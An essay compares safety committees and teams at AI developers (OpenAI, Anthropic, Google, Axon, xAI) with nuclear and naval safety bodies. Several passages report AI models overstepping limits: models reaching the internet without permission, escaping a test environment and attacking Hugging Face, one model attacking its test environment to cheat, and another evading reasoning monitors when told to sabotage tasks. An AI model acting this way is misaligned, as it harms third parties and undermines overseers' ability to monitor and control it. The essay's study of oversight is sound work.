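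| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Merger of two committees, 1953 | Full range of reviews until the cuts that began in 2025 |

An accident may be enough to start a safety body but not to keep it strong. The Navy began SUBSAFE, which protects submarines against flooding, two months after the *Thresher* sank. It limited how deep each submarine could dive until it passed a new certification. A captain therefore needed SUBSAFE's approval to make full use of the submarine, much as British engineers need their safety committee's advice before changing a plant. Forty years later the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure, that a separate organisation checked compliance, and that programme managers could not relax its requirements on their own. The headquarters office that NASA set up after *Challenger* lacked comparable protection.

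Naval Reactors is the best evidence that a safety body can stay strong without an accident of its own. It controls every aspect of the Navy's nuclear propulsion, and by 2003 its reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast a budget cycle or an impatient superior. If nobody offers a dissenting opinion, managers have to critically examine the issue themselves. The organisation also records the reason for every technical requirement, so that a later engineer does not remove one because nobody remembers why it is there.

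Naval Reactors also trains its staff on accidents at other organizations. Between 1996 and 2003 it taught more than 5,000 of them about the *Challenger* disaster, and senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session of the seminar. The board found that NASA had not used any of its own past accidents to train new engineers or future managers.

Naval Reactors is a permanent organisation with authority over technical requirements, so an advisory committee could copy its training and its treatment of dissent much more easily than its power. The board also chose it as an example of success, and another organisation with the same habits might have had an accident. The Navy had lost two nuclear-powered submarines in the 1960s, so its engineers were familiar with disaster.

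Near misses can also prompt a review, as they did at NASA in 1999. But a warning without an accident may not be enough to get problems fixed. The review team identified many of the right problems, but NASA had still not solved them when *Columbia* launched.

The reactor committee is the strongest counterexample among advisory committees, since required reviews kept it busy for decades, through quiet periods as well as after Three Mile Island. The current case for cutting it resembles the Kraft report's case for cutting NASA's safety staff, because both depend on the maturity of the technology and the people who manage it. The argument is stronger for nuclear power, which has thousands of reactor-years of experience in the United States, than it was for the shuttle, which had flown fewer than a hundred times. It is weakest for new kinds of reactor, which have little or no operating record.

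## Safety bodies at AI developers that were closed

Few of the safety bodies that AI developers have closed lasted long enough for years without accidents to weaken them. Google ended an advisory council nine days after announcing it, and OpenAI's best-known safety team lasted about ten months. These bodies closed mostly because of the terms on which the companies set them up and what happened when a leader left or members objected.

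Press accounts often confuse committees with staff teams. A committee meets from time to time to consider what others bring to it, whereas a staff team employs people to do research or testing. When OpenAI formed its board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Fortune (2024) called it a new team with the same charge as the superalignment team, which OpenAI had just closed. It also described the superalignment team's departed leaders as members of "the safety committee". The new committee could not replace the old team, because the team had done research and the committee was to make recommendations about safety decisions.

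| Body | Kind | Began | Size | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council | Committee | March 2019 | 8 | Google closed it in April 2019 |
| Axon's AI Ethics Board | Committee | 2018 | 13 | Nine members resigned in June 2022 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board | Committee | 2021 | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's superalignment team | Staff team | July 2023 | About 25 | OpenAI closed it in May 2024 |
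| OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | Staff team | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI closed it in October 2024 |
| OpenAI's mission alignment team | Staff team | September 2024 | 7 | OpenAI closed it by February 2026 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness team | Staff team | 2023 | Unknown | Reported closed in July 2026; OpenAI denies it |

### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Google asked the council to consider hard questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The eight members included a philosopher, a privacy researcher, a former US deputy secretary of state and the head of a drone company. The council was to meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary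 of the discussions afterward. The announcement did not commit Google to bring any particular project to the council or to respond to its advice.

MIT Technology Review (2019) wrote that Google hoped the council would help it avoid scandals and employee protests. Instead, the choice of members set off a protest within days. Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reported that Google employees campaigned against Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and that the drone executive's presence revived worries about military uses of AI. Mobile World Live reported that the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti withdrew, saying the council was not the "right forum".

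On 4 April Google added a note to the top of its original announcement, saying that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions. The council had probably never met.

The critics objected to particular members more than to the idea of a council, so Google could have changed the membership and kept the council. But it had named the members and launched the council on the same day, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand. Sizewell C's safety committee, by contrast, held shadow meetings for years before it became official.

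### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an AI Ethics Board of AI ethicists, law professors and campaigners for police reform and civil liberties. The board could only advise, but for several years Axon often listened. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with influencing Axon's decisions to leave facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

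In spring 2022 Axon's AI ethics board considered a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would use only where they might otherwise fire a gun. Members voted 8 to 4 against the trial. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls Axon would need. They had also begun work on a public report.

On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan. It wanted to station armed drones in schools and other public places and link them to surveillance cameras. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, said Axon had never asked members to review any use in schools, according to WIRED's *Axon’s Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*. Axon had previously committed to consulting members, and they had pleaded with the company to hold back.

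Nine of the 13 members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June, and the company paused its Taser drone project. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had argued that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. Smith called it unfortunate that members had left before the company could address their technical questions. In Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Friedman replied that Axon was at least a couple of years from having a working product, so it had no reason to skip the board. Under British nuclear rules, a project that far off would not have qualified for the urgent route around a committee either.

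Eight members had voted against the trial and nine resigned, so at least one of those who resigned had supported it or not voted. Axon's failure to consult the board probably mattered more to that person than the drones did.

The resignations halted the plan for Taser-armed drones, which the board's vote had not done, though heavy public criticism may also have contributed. Members can resign only once. The four who stayed would have been too few for a valid meeting under a British nuclear licence. Axon had no such licence, and Smith said it would continue to seek "diverse perspectives". Reilly reports in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that the company later bought a maker of military drones.

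### The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI came closer to requiring referral. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review by their joint Deployment Safety Board before a model was first released or put into a further product. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) says the companies set up the process in 2021 and used it on several models, including GPT-4.

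Microsoft appears to have bypassed the board at least once. In 2022 it tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave similar testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, NeuronFeed reported. Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 may still be true, since the review could have followed the Indian test.

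Microsoft was breaking an agreement with a business partner rather than the terms of a licence, and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons not to object publicly.

It is unclear whether Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board still exists. Neither company seems to have announced its end, so it could have lapsed without outsiders noticing. Microsoft now describes its own central process for checking AI products before release, and OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group. These may have replaced the board, or the board may still review the OpenAI models that Microsoft uses.

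### OpenAI's staff teams

OpenAI announced its **superalignment team** in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than all of humanity. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power but never delivered it, according to Fortune (2024). When both leaders resigned in May 2024, the company told the remaining staff that it was closing the team and reassigning them.

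According to Quartz, OpenAI said other research groups would absorb the work. Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) blamed the change on the race between companies to build more capable systems.

OpenAI's broken promise of computing power counts against it more than closing the team does, since a company can have good reasons to reorganise research. The team was in a similar position to NASA's safety staff, who relied on money from the programmes they checked, except that OpenAI had made a public commitment, which nobody could enforce.

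The **AGI Readiness team** advised OpenAI on whether the company and society were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI closed the team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage had been one of the nine who resigned from Axon's board. In the case brought by Musk, who owns a competitor of OpenAI, former team member Campbell testified that OpenAI had changed from a research-focused organisation into something more like a product company. Courthouse News reported that former directors also said they had raised concerns about safety processes.

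OpenAI's **mission alignment team** promoted the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, to employees and the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. In early 2026 OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Data Phoenix reported that OpenAI called the team a support function and the change a routine reorganisation.

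TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* wrongly described Achiam as the former head of the alignment team, a separate group that researches how to make models follow human intentions. The mission alignment team also checked that OpenAI's operations matched its stated aims, but its closure was probably the least important of these closures for safety. By August, Achiam had left the company too.

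Accounts differ on what happened to OpenAI's **Preparedness team**, which tests whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) provided for this team and the Safety Advisory Group. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI closed the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

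An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), the company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff in existing teams now handled these subjects separately. OpenAI and the newspaper therefore agree on much of the arrangement and differ mainly over whether it is still a team.

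In 2025, after the group had lost two heads in less than a year, a spokesperson described its work as spread across several teams. The next head, Dylan Scandinaro, joined from Anthropic in February 2026 and moved about five months later to study self-improving AI. The group may have wound down gradually over two years rather than closed on a single date.

### Did the work continue?

Moving safety staff into other teams can be sensible. TNW pointed out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, and that staff who sit beside the engineers may understand the models better. But safety staff may then answer to the people whose work they assess, as they did on NASA's System Safety Review Panel after the shuttle programme took it over. In July 2026, when OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, the company placed its safety teams under Mia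 Glaese, as vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that safety had come under a research leader.

Two later decisions are the best evidence that OpenAI kept testing its models and acting on the results. In early August the company slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached what it called a critical threshold. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. In September the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in alignment tests. Neither decision shows whether the tests were as thorough as before, or whether anyone was still combining the results for different risks.

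The superalignment team's work fared worse. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI since Sutskever and Leike. One was John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over the alignment research when Leike resigned. Because researchers who were supposed to absorb the team's work left within months, much of the original programme probably did not survive, although OpenAI has since hired others and published alignment research.

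In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Their open letter asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly. OpenAI said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information and denied that their safety concerns had played any part. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company pointed to its published research on monitoring and said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

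The published research is evidence of continuing work, but outsiders cannot judge the reasons for the dismissals without seeing the investigation. The researchers addressed their letter to the board, its Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. So OpenAI's committees seem to have outlasted several of its teams, but a committee that reviews test results depends on the staff who produce them.

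### Other developers in 2026

At Elon Musk's xAI, safety work may have lapsed without a formal decision. *Half of xAI’s founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026. *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* (The Decoder) quotes a former employee as saying there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Another source told The Verge that safety was "a dead org". *Everyone’s job is safety* (MEXC, 2026) reports that Musk attributed some departures to a reorganisation for speed and responded to the safety complaints by saying that safety was everyone's job.

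The former employees spoke anonymously and may have had grievances, but Musk's reply did not name anyone whose specific job was to check safety. In June Devin Kim, a former engineer, sued xAI, claiming it had fired him in September 2025 shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)).

Meta recruited the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a security start-up, in June 2026 and let them go about four months later. A spokesperson blamed different ways of working and said the company remained committed to safety research, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*. Under the reported plan, two of the three founders were to report to one executive and the third to another, so the group may never have sat in one part of the company. Meta lost expertise when the group left,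 but it did not close a safety committee.

No similar closure at Google DeepMind or Microsoft seems to have made the news in 2026. That is weak evidence that their safety teams are intact, since reporters have little to write about when a team loses people slowly.

### What the closed bodies had in common

In every case, the company could change or end the arrangement itself. Google ended its arrangement with just a note on its website. Axon could announce a product its board had not seen, even though it had promised to consult the board, and Microsoft could run a test before the joint board had reviewed the model.

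Losing people mattered as much to these closures as the wording of any charter. Superalignment and AGI Readiness ended when their leaders resigned, Google's council collapsed in a dispute over its membership, and Axon's board lost most of its members at once. A British nuclear company must replace the only independent member of its safety committee if that person leaves, but OpenAI had no duty to replace Leike or Brundage, so it could close their teams when they resigned.

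These weak terms alone cannot explain why the bodies closed, because OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has survived since 2024 under a charter the company wrote. Researchers would have to compare closed bodies with surviving ones of the same age to find out how much the terms mattered, but the companies have not published enough about either group.

Outsiders also learned of the closures in inconsistent ways. Google announced its decision the same day, but journalists broke the news about mission alignment and Preparedness. The nearest nuclear rule for a staff team is Condition 36 of a British site licence, which requires the company to control any organisational or staffing change that might affect safety and lets the regulator hold back the most significant changes. Under a similar condition, OpenAI would have had to record an advance assessment of how dividing up the Preparedness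 work might affect safety, and the regulator could have checked the company's denial against that record.

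## Safety bodies now in force at AI developers, compared with a nuclear safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has outlived several of the company's safety teams, but it was weak at first. When the board formed it on 28 May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its four directors included Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions it would review. The other five members were senior employees, including the heads of security and of the Preparedness team. Under ONR's test for nuclear committees, none of the nine original members would have been independent, because all were directors or employees.

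The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's safeguards within 90 days. The company promised to publish an update on the recommendations it adopted, but made no such promise about any it rejected. A British nuclear company has to report rejected recommendations to its regulator.

Altman left OpenAI's safety committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter became its chair. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. None of these three worked for OpenAI, but all of them also sat on its board.

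### The agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI's non-profit parent used to control its business through a structure that limited investors' profits. To raise money more easily, OpenAI wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in October 2025, after OpenAI accepted conditions.

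Under these conditions, the committee belongs to the board of the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can observe all of that board's meetings. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

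Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). But the agreements made those powers harder to remove. Before October 2025, OpenAI could have changed the committee on its own, as Google did with its advisory council, whereas now it would also have to answer to two state officials.

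Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who had opposed the restructuring, examined OpenAI's compliance with 20 of its commitments. The critics found that OpenAI had clearly met five, including the one on the committee's power over releases. They presumed that it was complying with another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. The contract that gives the committee its rights over the company is unpublished, so outsiders do not know which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions.

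The critics were more worried about staff. The company must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, but they found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time for the committee, whose members are part-time directors. Nathan Calvin of the non-profit Encode told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee if it could hire staff. Ten months later he signed the report. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety.

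A committee without staff depends on the company to choose and summarise its evidence. The review board at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had a similar weakness and missed the corrosion of the reactor's lid.

The agreements also gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreements' first year, called this the bare minimum because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards.

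Before joining the committee, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded a research centre on it. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also advises the US government's centre for testing advanced models, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

ONR would probably treat Kolter as independent, and might accept Christiano too despite his old job at OpenAI, as long as neither has a financial interest in the company beyond his fees. The announcement of Christiano's appointment does not cover whether he has such an interest.

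### Delayed releases and an unwatched experiment

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever delayed a release. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information before its final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said the company had not resisted.

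This is much better evidence than a charter because Kolter gave it under oath and it shows how the committee works in practice. The committee seems to do a final review of at least some models, and it can slow a release just by asking a question. But Kolter is describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long, or what changed as a result.

Some of OpenAI's worst safety decisions of 2026 involved unreleased models. In May, models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission. Not For Private Gain reconstructs what happened next from OpenAI's reports and press accounts. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity with a test of the models' hacking skills, but advised no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed hacking tests three days later. The agents got out again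 and broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation.

A British nuclear company would have faced a clearer rule, because Condition 22 of the site licence covers experiments on existing plant as well as modifications. The company's arrangements under that condition could have sent a dangerous experiment to the committee in advance. But OpenAI's staff thought the June activity did not justify stopping the test, and a nuclear engineer who made the same misjudgement could also keep an experiment from the committee.

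### Clearing Astra and shelving its successor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, the company had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

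The company published some of its evidence. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another experiment, testers gave the models very difficult or impossible hacking tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding system. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

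However, Astra was also harder to monitor. Developers use software to check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something it should not do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control over this reasoning than Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes avoid detection.

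Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's tests, but the company was also losing some of its ability to notice if Astra misbehaved outside those tests. A committee could reasonably have spent a whole meeting on that combination. OpenAI disclosed the problem and extended its monitoring, but neither of its accounts mentions the Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the committee oversee managers' decisions but does not require it to vote before a release. Kolter testified about a final review, so the committee probably considered Astra, but nobody has confirmed this publicly.

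The committee's role in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is just as unclear. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Christiano had joined the committee 19 days earlier, but no available account links his arrival to the decision.

The two decisions are weak evidence about the committee, because the Safety Advisory Group and the company's managers could have made both without it.

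### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that chooses directors and relies on them to keep the company to its public purpose. The trust does not review models before release.

The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which pays no dividends. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that these shares let the trustees elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The increases depended on time and on how much money the company raised, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority.

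Anthropic disclosed more about the arrangement in October 2026, when it filed to go public. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The company's seven co-founders jointly hold one share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority of the founders decides, four of them can outvote all the public shareholders combined on those matters.

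If the trustees decided on a Monday that Anthropic should not release a model that Friday, they could advise the board and managers against it. If the managers went ahead, the trustees could not dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to replace some of the directors they had elected and wait for the new majority to act. By then customers might have been using the model for weeks.

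The trust might influence directors faster than it could use its formal powers, because they know it can remove them. But the arrangement is better suited to a long disagreement about the company's direction than to a dispute over one urgent release.

According to Anthropic, existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and none of them has a financial stake in it. The trustees would therefore do well on the financial part of ONR's test of independence. But no outsider can reject a trustee, whereas ONR can reject a member of a nuclear committee. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the commentator thezvi, describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health.

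The trust's power has no end date, so nobody has to renew it, but it can be amended. An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that shareholders could apparently overrule or change the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. The filing has since disclosed some of those details. Besides the founders' share, it creates a class of shares that lets employees vote on certain special matters, and thezvi concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust by voting together.

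This gives the trust some protection from investors who want faster profits, but less from the people who run the company. If most of the founders leave, their special share will disappear while the trust keeps its seats, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which is closer in form to OpenAI's. Reuters listed two members, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, which is useful experience of a regulated industry. But two directors would struggle to advise with authority on hacking, biological weapons and models that deceive their testers. The British nuclear rule sets a quorum of five, which a committee of two could not meet.

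### Review groups at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Other large developers have mostly kept safety review among their own managers. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* named an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council among the internal bodies that would review the company's response to dangerous capabilities. Microsoft's framework from the same month left the final decision to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates. Meta's relied on a team of reviewers from several disciplines.

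These groups may work well, since their members know the models and can meet on short notice. But the frameworks did not require outside members or set a quorum, so an outsider would struggle to notice if a group stopped meeting.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also let employees report dangers anonymously, and must pass these reports to officers and directors at least quarterly. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

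The quarterly reports give directors safety information that managers cannot simply cut off. But, like the American rules on hazardous waste, the law does not require a committee.

A developer can also break the law by departing from its own published framework, so it has a reason to promise little. Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of promising little in its Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules. The critics call it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote voluntarily.

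| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (enforceable) |
|---|---|---|
| Model reaches a critical capability | OpenAI stops further development until safeguards are ready | No equivalent commitment |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging risks and safeguards | No equivalent responsibility |
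| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely not covered |

The table follows the critics' reading. OpenAI has continued to use the voluntary framework and slowed Astra's development under it. It also screens models for alignment problems before employees use them. The company may have wanted to keep its legal document narrow, as many companies would. Even so, future management could abandon the voluntary promises with less legal risk.

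American nuclear utilities had a similar opportunity once they had moved their committee rules out of their licences.

The voluntary framework is also out of date. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated the April 2025 version, which predates the committee's agreed power to halt a release. That version also contained no detailed safeguards for models at the critical level. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. In August the company said it would update the framework.

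The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a committee. Companies that sign it agree to make someone responsible for overseeing systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models. They can give this job to a board committee or another suitable independent body. The code does not set a quorum or let a regulator reject members. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

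### The comparison, requirement by requirement

In this table, "not public" means that published accounts do not settle the question. The company may have a rule that outsiders cannot see.

| Requirement | British nuclear safety committee | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves members | Company appoints; ONR can reject | Foundation appoints; no outside approval reported | Existing trustees choose, after consulting Anthropic |
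| Quorum | Five, including one independent member | Not public | Not public |
| Required referrals | Most significant plant changes, and anything ONR specifies | Changes to the Frontier Governance Framework; rule for model releases not public | None for model releases in accounts of the filing |
| Minutes sent outside | To ONR within 14 days | Not public; committee treats proceedings as confidential | Not public |
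| Notice of rejected advice | To ONR, with reasons | Not public | Not public |
| Power to stop | None | Can halt a release | Indirect, by replacing directors |
| Who can amend or abolish | Changes to the terms need ONR's approval; licence requires a committee | Not fully public; agreements with two attorneys general protect it | Founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading |
| Evidence of use | Minutes, which ONR reads, and inspections | Two formal requests for delay, and others caused by questions | Trust-appointed directors form a majority of the board |

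OpenAI's committee can halt a release, whereas a nuclear committee can only advise. Limiting a committee to advice has an advantage, because members who approve a plant change share responsibility for it and may then find it harder to criticise.

A nuclear committee can manage without a veto because ONR has its own powers and learns of rejected advice early enough to use them. OpenAI's committee has to be both adviser and final check, because OpenAI needs no regulator's permission to release a model that the committee decides not to halt. OpenAI's committee therefore needs a veto more than a nuclear committee does.

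The power to halt a release is also easier to use badly than the power to advise. An advisory committee risks little by raising a doubtful point, but members who can halt a release may wait until they are nearly certain if doing so would cost the company a great deal of money. Kolter's evidence suggests that members have found a gentler way to delay releases, since their questions did so more often than their formal requests.

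For the rest of the table, the Safety Advisory Group may be a fairer comparison. Like a nuclear committee, it examines technical proposals and advises managers, who can reject its advice. But its members are all OpenAI leaders. If managers overrule it, the committee should be able to find out, but the Preparedness Framework does not require OpenAI to tell a regulator.

The missing quorum is easy to overlook. The committee had four members in November 2025, so Christiano's arrival would have made it five if nobody else had joined or left. A nuclear committee of five would be two members below its required size and would need all five at each meeting to have a quorum. If each member attended 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would be present at only 33 per cent of meetings.

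OpenAI could adopt a less strict quorum of three of the five members, including either Kolter or Christiano. With the same attendance, about 92 per cent of meetings would be valid. OpenAI may already have a rule like this. Without one, the members who also sit on the company's board could end up making a decision about a powerful model on their own.

Those members must ignore shareholders' interests when they make safety decisions, but they consider those interests again when they turn to other business. OpenAI must train directors of both boards each year in how to handle their duties. The two directors it added to both boards in 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, although nothing public suggests that they sit on the committee.

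OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive the sale. The attorneys general would presumably object if those rights did not survive, but the public cannot read the contract to check.

### What outside reviewers can check

In August 2026 the non-profit research groups METR and Redwood Research published a brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack, on the same day that OpenAI published its technical report. They examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The investigation was a valuable check on OpenAI's account of its models, but the critics who wrote the following month still could not tell what the committee had known.

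OpenAI has since given outsiders more regular access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first groups to assess OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. The protocols cover the assessors' workspace, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings. Anthropic also plans to admit embedded evaluators, according to thezvi.

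These assessors could discover things that an ONR inspector would find hard to spot in minutes, such as whether a monitor catches a model that is trying to evade it. But they work by agreement with OpenAI, which could decline to extend the pilot, whereas a nuclear company cannot ask ONR to leave. Their announced subjects also do not include the committee, so their reports may never show how often it meets or whether managers follow its advice.

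California's attorney general has a better chance of finding out. OpenAI's leaders must meet regularly with the attorney general's office, which can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. At one of these meetings, an official could ask for the committee's attendance records and a list of the models it has reviewed. Neither side has published how often they meet or what they discuss.

The agreements also require OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission, and by September 2026 the first was nearly due. The critics asked the company to use the report to explain when the committee had used its powers, what staff it had, and how it had learned of safety incidents. In describing the agreements, they do not mention any duty to answer those questions.
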